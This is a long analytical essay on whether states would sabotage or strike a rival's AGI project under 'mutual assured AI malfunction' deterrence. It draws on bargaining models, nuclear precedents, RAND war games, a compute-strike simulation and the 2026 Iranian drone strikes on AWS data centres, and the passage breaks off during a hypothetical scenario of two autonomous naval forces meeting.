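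Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The bargaining model suggests one reason. A state with a monopoly is at the height of its power and knows its position will get worse. If it has a 90 per cent chance of winning now and a 50 per cent chance after its rival catches up, and war would inflict losses of 0.1, it can expect 0.8 from fighting and at most 0.46 from peace. A state that is already behind may have only a 40 per cent chance of winning and face losses of 0.35. It can then expect 0.05 from fighting and at least 0.1 from the best available peace, even if it will soon be helpless.

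The usual scenario in discussions of MAIM is China sabotaging an American project. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater risk of open war would come later, when the US government already had AGI and saw that China was about to get it. The United States would then have the most to lose from a rival's success and be the state best able to act.

According to the passages that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the changes will be fast and the advantage of being first will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Explaining how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely, but officials who know little about AI could panic when a rival announces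 a breakthrough, having had no time to prepare a safer response than an attack.

Delaney's estimates sound much less reassuring. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage or attack to delay American AI development by at least six months, which makes the chance of both 42 per cent. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down, so the chance of the whole sequence is about 25 per cent.

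These are one researcher's judgements, but they need not contradict the RAND finding. Delaney's list of attacks begins with hacking and China secretly hiring criminals to cut cables, and he considers each more violent step much less likely than the one before. Burdette and Demelash were judging the risk of war. Covert sabotage could be fairly likely even if war is unlikely, as long as the sabotage does not lead to war.

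### Nuclear deterrence and the fear of losing it

Nuclear weapons make attacking a rival more dangerous today. They also make waiting less frightening if they can still deter the rival once it has superintelligence. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons will still deter in that case, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

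To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy nearly all its weapons before it can use them. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, and each attempt was independent of the others. Three warheads would survive on average, and the attacker would have about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. The attacker could not rehearse the operation under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver the weapons. A perfect missile defence would face similar obstacles. Fearon therefore thinks that even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups to build weapons of mass destruction and to undermine societies from within.

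Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that feared losing its deterrent might attack even if the fear was technically absurd. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, warns in his chapter that a state in this position could feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

This reply shows that Fearon's argument may not reassure anyone, but a large obstacle to an attack remains. A Chinese leader who feared that American AI would disarm China in two years would still face the full American arsenal this year. He could respond at less risk by building more missiles, hiding them better or preparing to launch them on warning. Those steps could make a later crisis more dangerous even if no one attacked a data centre.

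Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slow to guard against a loss of control but also slow to start a war. As a counterexample, they cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, since leaders would then have evidence rather than just a theory, though they might have little time to act on it.

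### What a rival can see

To time an attack well, a government would need to know how close its rival was to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can see enough of the other's progress for MAIM to be stable.

Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well despite its low reported cost. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Intelligence agencies must also follow many laboratories, some with several sites, and progress may come in bursts too quick for them to track. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information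 to make its work look less advanced.

Poor information can lead a state to imagine a threat or miss a real one. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design until China was already dominant. Suppose that 5 out of 100 large AI projects are dangerous, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also 10 per cent of the others. It would raise about 14 alarms, of which nine or ten would be false, so an alarm would mean only a 32 per cent chance of real danger. In the bargaining example, that chance is enough to justify an attack if the cost of war is 0.1 but not if it is 0.4. Mistaken attacks are therefore most likely to take the form of low-cost, deniable sabotage.

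AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government attacks because it expects the other to attack. This is possible, but the advantage of going first is smaller than in a nuclear war. American missiles that destroyed China's data centres would not stop China from attacking American ones unless they also destroyed the forces China would use.

Spying could cause trouble, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work as well. Security at Western laboratories has been poor, while Chinese companies work under a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. China may therefore see American projects fairly clearly, while the United States knows much less about secret Chinese ones. American leaders could then be more likely than Chinese leaders to attack by mistake.

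Supporters of MAIM answer that fully automated research would be hard to hide. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, written in the voice of the MAIM paper's authors, describes thousands of AIs at work, which rivals could detect and disrupt. Detection is plausible while such research needs enormous data centres, but a company could make the research harder to spot by running it on the same machines that serve its customers.

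Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make this problem better or worse. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, thinks the danger lies mainly in a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage answers that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but governments that fear sabotage have reason to keep their projects secret.

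### Red lines and credible threats

AI improves in small steps, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because a state can keep advancing without ever taking a step that seems worth a war. Some of their objections build on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's critique of MAIM (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

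In the bargaining model, a gradual loss of power is less likely to provoke an attack than a sudden one. If war cost 0.1, a declining state whose chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.1 in one jump would attack. If that chance fell by 0.05 at a time, the condition for attacking would not hold at any of the ten steps, though the state would end up just as weak. Its rival would still have to offer large concessions to keep the peace. Without them, resentment could build until a minor step set off a crisis.

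Delaney describes two ways that deterrence could work without an exact red line. First, a vague threat can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire. Second, an attacker can show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage and doing more damage if the work continues. Both approaches require time. David Abecassis objects to MAIM on the grounds that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. His objection is most serious here, because a government could not then use small attacks as warnings.

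Even a clear threat to attack a data centre may not be believable, because the target state could deter the attack by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that possible American dominance is a smaller risk than nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide its progress, though Wildeford and Delaney consider this strategy risky.

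American officials have some reason to doubt Chinese threats. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" and then done little. He also thinks China's leaders would have to rethink their military policy before firing missiles at an American data centre, and might not rethink it in time. A war over Taiwan could quickly change their thinking, because attacks on data centres would then be part of a war already under way.

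It is also unclear who would have to respond to the threat. In the United States, private companies decide which models to train, while the president decides whether to risk a war. A company might cross a Chinese red line before the White House knew. Threatening the president would help only if he could find out what the company was doing in time and order it to stop. Even then, he might refuse because backing down would look weak, even if the public preferred a settlement.

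Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can deter. This is reasonable when applied to a government deciding how fast to race, but less convincing when applied to the government that must carry out the threat, because it has to decide on a particular day that waiting another month is more dangerous than attacking.

### Attacks that presidents considered and declined

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some generals and public figures wanted it to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before the Soviets had a bomb. President Truman never adopted the idea. The American arsenal was small at first, planners doubted that it would stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe, and many Americans found the thought of an unprovoked attack repugnant. Officials also believed they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most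 probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

This is the closest historical match to the war that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely, in which a state fights to preserve a monopoly, but here the state with the monopoly chose not to fight. The CIA's error also shows that a government can lose its chance to attack because it does not know the chance is ending.

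In 1963 the Kennedy administration studied ways to destroy or delay China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but he was not interested. A State Department analyst concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power too little to justify an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb the following month.

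The Clinton administration came closer in 1994, when North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its Yongbyon reactor. The Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb the site. Defence secretary William Perry thought the strike would succeed, but planners warned that a resulting war could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in South Korea. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped bring about an agreement that froze the reactor. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

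| Possible target | Main reasons for declining | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Doubt that bombing would win the war quickly; moral objections; a belief that there was more time | First test in August 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | A small expected shift in power; no Soviet help | First test in October 1964 |
| North Korea, 1994 | The likely cost of a war; a chance to negotiate | Freeze until 2002, first test in 2006 |

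None of these countries had nuclear weapons when American leaders decided not to attack them. China and the United States both have them now, which should make an open attack on an AI project even less likely. The Soviet Union did consider attacking a nuclear-armed rival in 1969. After border clashes with China, its diplomats asked how others would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but it did not go ahead with one.

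This record is an imperfect guide for two reasons. First, states have not always held back. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in other countries, although none of those countries had nuclear weapons. Second, a first atomic bomb mainly protects its owner from attack, while superintelligence might let its owner dominate everyone else. Johnson's advisers could accept a Chinese bomb because they expected to remain much stronger than China. Chinese leaders who believed the strongest claims about superintelligence would not have that reassurance if a rival built it.

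### Simulated crises

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American company claims that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

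The exercise belongs to a series with a common format. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on another scenario, describes that format. Each run lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. RAND chooses them for their careers, knowledge and institutional experience. In the usual version, they play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and presents options from the members' staffs, and the group recommends a course of action. Girven, who writes about the exercises for the team that runs them, lists a scenario called Cyber Surprise in the same series.

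Many participants in Two Moonshots responded to China's programme by trying to speed up American AI. They often favoured public investment and looser energy regulations, and they looked for government data, some of it classified, that companies could use. They also wanted to know whether the claims about AGI were true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage supported more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

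Participants also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues do not recommend bombing or sabotaging the Chinese programme in their main findings, though some of the options participants weighed could have made a crisis with China more dangerous.

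Like the RAND study, Two Moonshots suggests that beliefs matter, because participants who faced the same events recommended opposite policies. It is much weaker evidence of how often a real government would attack, because participants did not have to live with the consequences, the staff options shaped what they discussed, and they were not put in the position of Chinese leaders who had fallen behind. Smith and colleagues present such exercises as a way to find out what information and plans officials would need, and Two Moonshots is more useful for that than for prediction.

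### Observations that would settle the question

Evidence about what leaders expect would be the most useful. Mazarr found that most Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition. If Chinese military writings or leaked intelligence assessments began to describe a short period in which China must act or lose its deterrent, the low estimates of the risk of war would need to rise. The same would be true if American documents treated a Chinese AGI as intolerable, particularly if the United States already had its own. War plans alone would be weaker evidence, because armed forces prepare for many wars their governments never intend to fight.

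It would also help to know how automated research affects the gap between the United States and China. If American laboratories automated most of their work and China remained about seven months behind in capability, the sudden shift that makes preventive war attractive would look unlikely. If the gap grew to several years' worth of progress, Powell's condition for war would be much closer to being met. Tests of missile defences or submarine-tracking systems would matter for Fearon's argument, since a few clear successes would make the fear of being disarmed much more reasonable.

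Governments could test how well they judge a rival's progress by recording their estimates of when the rival will reach a given capability and comparing them with what they later learn, as historians have done with the CIA's 1949 forecast. Frequent errors of several months would be a strong argument against any policy that relies on attacking at the last moment.

The most direct evidence would be a government catching another sabotaging a large training run. That would prove that states are willing to attack at the lower end of the escalation ladder, and the victim's response would show whether it regarded the sabotage as espionage or as an act of war. No such case has been reported so far, but this proves little because successful sabotage could look like a software fault.

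## Whether attacks would work and stay limited

The best available evidence suggests that an attack on a determined rival's AI project would gain little time if it were small enough to stay limited. An attack large enough to gain years would look like the start of a war. This evidence comes from a computer simulation, past attacks on nuclear programmes, and Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026.

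### A simulation of strikes on compute

A simulation published in 2026 estimates how far destroying compute would set back the United States or China. Its results are awkward for supporters of MAIM, even though the researcher who built it had Delaney as a mentor and later joined Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

The simulation estimates how much extra time a country would need after an attack to reach the "effective compute" required to build a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective compute counts better software as well as more chips, so an algorithm that halves the computing needed for a given result doubles effective compute. The modeller estimated how much compute each country will have, and at how many sites, by combining a forecast of the world's chip supply with Epoch AI's data on large clusters. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's compute and falls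 to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, because the modeller expects tighter controls on imports, smuggling and remote access. The simulation also converts compute into software progress, since researchers need chips for their experiments.

| Attack | Compute lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One round of strikes on the largest data centres | 50 to 90 per cent of what exists | Very little delay |
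| Strikes on chip factories alone | Most new chips for several years | A maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both together | Existing and future chips | A similar maximum, which declines less for later attacks |
| Continuing strikes | 90 per cent of what exists, then 90 per cent of each month's additions | The longest delays |

Overall, the modeller estimates that an attack would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence gained no more than about three years in any scenario. By then the defender would already have most of the chips it needed, so losing factories would matter less, and AI would be improving its own software quickly. An earlier attack would gain more time, but leaders would have less evidence that the danger was real.

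In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the median guess is that better software would produce a millionfold gain in effective compute during the first year after a company fully automates its research. At a steady pace, that is a tenfold gain every two months. If software kept improving at that speed, a company that lost 90 per cent of its chips would be set back only two months.

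Software would probably not keep that pace, however, because automated researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Epoch AI distinguishes improvements that help models of any size from those that matter mainly in large ones, such as multi-query attention, which saves memory. A laboratory with few chips left could still find improvements that work at small scale, but it might miss those that help only in a large model.

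The defender can also make better use of the chips that survive. In the simulation, the government gives the leading laboratory 90 per cent of the country's remaining compute and of all compute built later. The laboratory stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. These changes nearly cancel the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading laboratory has 25. The laboratory uses 37 per cent of its share to serve customers, the figure used in the simulation, leaving about 16 units for research. If an attack destroys half the country's compute and the government gives the laboratory 90 per cent of what remains, the laboratory has 45 units for research, nearly three times as many as before. The attacker would have to destroy more than about 82 per cent of the country's compute to leave the laboratory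 worse off. A weaker measure, such as a blockade of Taiwan, could speed up the American project if it frightened the US government into pooling the country's chips.

China may pool its chips before any attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that Beijing will concentrate compute so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. A country that had already done this would have fewer chips left to redistribute after an attack, and its largest clusters would be more attractive targets.

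The simulation probably underestimates the delay in some ways. It counts only chips, not the deaths of engineers or the disruption of a wider war. It also assumes that the defending government pays whatever is needed to keep construction on schedule, although the modeller expects investors and insurers to avoid sites that an enemy might bomb. But it also assumes that a given share of compute is destroyed, without testing whether enough missiles would get through. The forecasts of chip supply and software progress are uncertain too, so the range of one to five years is rough.

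### How new chips replace lost ones

Bombing data centres alone achieves so little in the simulation because compute grows back. If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it, the country would need about 2.5 years (log 10 ÷ log 2.5) to recover, assuming it regrows from the surviving tenth at the same rate.

But destroying a data centre does not slow the factories that make new chips. Before the attack, the country had 100 units of compute and expected to have 250 a year later, so it had 150 new units on the way. If they still arrive, it will have 160 units after a year, including the 10 that survived the attack. Without the attack, it would have reached 160 about six months earlier.

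| Time since the attack | Compute planned | Compute after the attack | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| One year | 250 | 160 | About six months |
| Two years | 625 | 535 | About two months |

The country also loses the work that the destroyed chips would have done before they were replaced. If the replacements arrive steadily, it does a little less than half the computing it had planned for the first year. The research delay therefore lasts longer than the chip shortage.

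If the attacker also halves the first year's deliveries, the country ends that year with 85 units, fewer than it had before the attack, and is about 14 months behind. An attacker who wants a long delay therefore has to stop the replacements, by attacking factories or returning to bomb each new data centre.

Two comparisons provide a rough check on these figures. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one or two years, somewhat less than the 2.5 years in the first calculation. China's top laboratories may have only about a sixteenth of the compute of their American counterparts but are about seven months behind, which suggests that a severe shortage of chips delays developers less than one might expect. But Chinese developers can learn from American models, and a country that was ahead before an attack would have no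 leader to learn from.

Replacement chips also need a building with enough electricity. The Carnegie Endowment found that getting power quickly matters more to a data centre's profitability than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. In wartime a government could override permit rules and give AI priority on the grid, but it could not produce large transformers quickly.

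Attacks on big data centres should become less effective over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that training spread across many sites and better algorithms will eventually let developers advance without huge clusters. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

### Lessons from attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times to keep a rival from getting nuclear weapons. The targets were expensive and hard to replace, as large data centres are.

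| Attack | Target | Estimated delay | Retaliation | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor | Disputed | None directly | Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment |
| Stuxnet on Iran, about 2009–10 | Centrifuges at Natanz | From almost nothing to two years | No open response; US officials later blamed Iran for attacks on bank websites | Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching |
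| Israel on Syria, 2007 | A reactor at al-Kibar | Apparently permanent | None | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment sites, scientists and other targets | From a few months to two years | Missiles at Israel and at a US base in Qatar | Iran cut back cooperation with inspectors |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2026 | Many targets in a wider war | Hard to separate from the effects of the war | Missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states | Still unclear |

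Osirak is the most disputed case. Israel destroyed the reactor before it began operating, which closed Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied Iraqi sources, argues that the nuclear programme had been poorly organised until then and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to building a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, said the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the attack, though some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved false. Defenders of the attack reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb and that Iraq still had none when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991. The attack may have delayed the plutonium route while speeding up Iraq's secret work on a bomb. A government with only a moderate interest in superintelligence might likewise commit to building it if a rival bombed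 its leading laboratory.

The Syrian case was the clearest success. Syria had a single reactor, built with North Korean help, and would have struggled to replace it. Israel kept quiet about the attack for more than a decade and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so President Assad could avoid retaliating without admitting a humiliation. A large American AI company has many sites and a stream of new chips, so it could replace a lost data centre more easily. Its customers would also notice the outage within minutes, so neither side could hide the attack.

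The attacks on Iran in June 2025 show how hard it is to measure how long an attack delays a nuclear program, even afterward. An early American intelligence assessment put the setback at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Less than nine months after the June attacks, Iran was under attack again, in a much larger war. An attack on AI projects could likewise gain only a year or two and leave the attacker to choose between attacking again and accepting the result.

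Retaliation was mild in most of these cases, but they are weak evidence about a conflict between the United States and China, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons and the attackers were much stronger in the air. Iran deliberately limited its response to the 2025 American strikes. It gave warning before attacking the base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed. In 2026, facing a broader campaign, it hit a much wider range of targets, including data centres in countries that hosted American bases.

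AI projects also differ from nuclear ones because a laboratory can keep copies of a model's weights in several cities, whereas Iran cannot copy a centrifuge or a stock of uranium. If the laboratory had saved its recent progress elsewhere, bombing a data centre would interrupt a training run without destroying the model.

### What happened to Amazon's data centres

Iran's strikes on 1 March are the best evidence of how well a large commercial data centre withstands a military attack. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

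AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to keep working if another zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that about 60 services failed. The outages affected banks, payments and food delivery.

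AWS at first expected to need at least a day to restore power to the UAE site, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that most customers had moved in time, some of them using backups.

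The attacks damaged the data centres more than the region's AI plans. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran was trying to make investors hesitate and failed. By September, the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project, and was considering spreading the facilities out, putting some underground and making them blast-resistant (The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Amazon can afford to replace a few buildings, though perhaps not in the same place, since it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

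In The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a security firm estimates that features such as perimeter walls and server protection would add 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre. The firm sells blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making protection sound affordable. Such measures might stop a small drone or limit a fire, but would not stop a large missile. According to a consultant in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, the industry had worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives than about missiles, and few companies were building underground.

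None of this shows how long an attack would delay an AI project. The damaged sites provided ordinary cloud services, and no public evidence shows that they were training a leading model. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but does not disclose whether the strikes affected that work. The sites were also within range of cheap Iranian drones. China would need weapons with a much longer range, or agents already in the country, to hit data centres in the American interior.

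Iran later threatened a site being built specifically for AI. Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* describes the target as a data centre in Abu Dhabi that is part of OpenAI's Stargate project. According to DataCenterNews, Iran made the threat conditional on further American military action. Iran was threatening an expensive American-backed project to deter attacks on itself, not to slow the development of AI.

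Early reports of war damage can be unreliable. According to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that the UAE authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drones. AWS also had reasons to reassure its customers, so its later admission of permanent losses is more believable than its first estimate of the repair time.

### Sabotage by hacking

Hacking is less likely than bombing to start a war, partly because the victim can take time to investigate or keep the incident secret, and could rarely do either after a missile strike from another country.

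The damage from an attack may not last. Stuxnet slowed Iran's work for a time, but Iranian engineers found and removed it. Each attack also tends to reveal a weakness, which the defender can fix. After several attacks, an AI company would probably disconnect its most sensitive systems from the internet and screen its staff more carefully, making the next attack harder.

Repeated attacks also make it more likely that the victim will identify the attacker. Suppose each successful operation delays a laboratory by two months and carries a 30 per cent chance of exposing the government behind it. A year's delay would take six operations, and the chance that at least one of them exposed the government would be about 88 per cent. The victim might then treat all six as a single campaign and respond more forcefully than it would to any one of them.

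A victim that is unsure who attacked it may also blame the wrong country, and a third government might welcome a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. A frightened government could even mistake a software fault for an attack and retaliate. Bombing makes the attacker easier to identify, but its intentions are harder to judge because the victim may not know whether another wave is coming.

The United States has not made clear how it would respond if a state attacked American AI infrastructure or stole a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls on the government to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions. It recommends a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter, less specific public warning.

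Better defences could make hacking less appealing. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that builders can already use proven technology to protect models from the most capable states, partly through equipment that lets data flow in only one direction. The proposal is for data centres that run finished models, and a training site would be harder to isolate because researchers keep changing its code and data. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that the United States needs to spend at least $2 billion more on physical and computer security for AI data centres by 2030, a small sum compared with what companies spend on the data centres themselves.

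If hacking became too difficult, a rival would still have options short of missiles. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that foreign propaganda could inflame local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they depend on. This would carry little risk of war, but it would work too slowly to stop a laboratory only weeks from superintelligence.

### Why a larger attack is harder to contain

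The longer an attacker wants to delay a rival's AI development, the harder it is to keep the conflict limited. In the simulation, a delay of several years requires strikes on dozens of data centres and chip factories. Some sites contain several buildings, so the attack could take many more missiles than there are sites. The defender would have only minutes to decide whether the attack was aimed just at its AI industry or also at its armed forces. If some of the missiles could carry nuclear warheads, it might fear a nuclear attack.

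Many of the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, so attacking them would bring in at least one more government and damage industries everywhere that use advanced chips. China would also suffer, because it still relies on imported or smuggled Nvidia chips, and Nvidia depends on Taiwanese factories. The modeller considers a Chinese attack on this scale almost infeasible, because the United States has more data centres and China's armed forces are less able to operate far from home. An American attack on China would be easier but still extremely dangerous.

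MAIM relies on the country that is behind to threaten the leader. This is a weakness because China would have the most trouble carrying out the attacks at the top of the escalation ladder. It could not hide its part in dozens of strikes on the American mainland or count on keeping the fighting limited.

A smaller attack would be easier to contain, but the attacker would need very good intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced AI there. The attacker would risk nuclear war without delaying the project.

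Supporters of MAIM can answer that a temporary delay can still be useful. If China were seven months behind and set the United States back a year, it would be five months ahead, provided it escaped similar damage. Even a delay of a few months might give the two governments time to agree on inspections. The prospect of losing its lead could also persuade a government to negotiate before anyone attacked.

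These benefits depend on the victim not responding in kind. The United States would probably strike Chinese data centres in return, and China has fewer chips to recover with. A government that had just been attacked would also have strong reasons to move its AI work into protected military sites and to distrust any offer of inspections. The time gained would then be less useful for diplomacy than the same amount gained through an agreement.

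### Evidence that would narrow the estimates

AI companies could test one of the simulation's main assumptions by taking half the chips away from some research teams for a month or two and comparing their progress with that of teams that kept theirs. If the teams with fewer chips hardly slowed down, the case for striking data centres would be weaker still. If they nearly stopped making progress, even a partial loss of compute late in an intelligence explosion might gain more time than it does in the simulation.

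Companies could also practise moving a training run to another site after a sudden failure. The time this took, together with the share of their compute they normally use for research, would show how much a government could gain by pooling the surviving chips. Amazon has promised an update on its Bahrain operations in early 2027, which may show how long it takes to replace a badly damaged region.

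Retaliation is harder to study because leaders may behave differently in a real crisis. War games could at least test whether experienced officials can tell sabotage from an accident, and whether they recognise a strike on a data centre as limited. The most useful games would give Chinese and American teams different information and let each respond to the other's mistakes. If most teams kept the conflict contained after one strike but not after 20, supporters of MAIM would have reason to drop the more severe attacks from the escalation ladder and concentrate on the milder ones.

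## Whether AI in weapons and command makes crises more dangerous

How each side reacts partly determines whether a limited attack stays limited, and armed forces are handing more of that reaction to AI. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors, picks out possible targets and passes them to commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven roughly matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior officers in minutes what had once taken hours or days.

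Such speed is useful once a war has begun, but in a crisis that leaders still hope to end peacefully, it could leave them less time to find out what is happening. No two largely autonomous forces have yet faced each other in a major crisis, so the evidence comes from accidents with older systems, experiments with future officers, and simulations in which AI plays national leaders.

### How military AI could escalate a crisis

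Faster analysis can give commanders more time to decide. If software interprets a radar warning in one minute instead of ten, a commander gains nine minutes to check it. But if the rival has also sped up, waiting becomes more dangerous, and the commander may use that time to attack first. Each side then has a reason to let machines make more decisions on their own. Rendall and colleagues warn that this pressure could extend to decisions about launching nuclear weapons, especially in a weaker state that is losing ground.

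Machines can also react to one another faster than people can step in. In May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes, before they recovered most of the loss. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, but rival armed forces have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both sides.

Governments use their forces to send signals, and autonomy makes those signals harder to read. When a crewed warship turns back, the other side can infer that its captain or government wants to avoid a fight. An autonomous boat that turns back may have received an order, followed a standing rule or run low on fuel. The other side could miss a deliberate act of restraint, or mistake a software fault for a threat.

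Keeping an officer in charge of each decision helps only if the officer checks what the machine proposes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, can make those checks less careful. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Officers who catch 80 per cent of the mistakes approve ten wrong strikes. If they are in a hurry and catch only 20 per cent, they approve 40. Better software may not solve the problem, because Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more errors from automation bias when a system is almost always right.

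Their own experiment is more encouraging. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries who did the same task. Their training may explain the difference, though the experiment could not prove it. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, in conditions very different from those in a command post under attack.

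Hidden tampering could mislead even a careful officer. An enemy might corrupt the data a military AI relies on, or feed the AI images designed to fool it. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that an adversary had already hacked its systems. It would overestimate its chances and refuse to compromise. The adversary could not easily correct the mistake, because revealing the tampering would let the victim repair it. If the victim found the tampering in the middle of a crisis, it might conclude that an attack was about to start.

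### An encounter between two autonomous forces

Suppose countries A and B both claim a reef, and each patrols it with uncrewed boats and drones. Officers on both sides have approved the rules the machines follow. A current then pushes one of A's boats across the boundary that B claims.

| Time | What happens | How the other side's software classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A's boat drifts 200 metres over the line | An intrusion |
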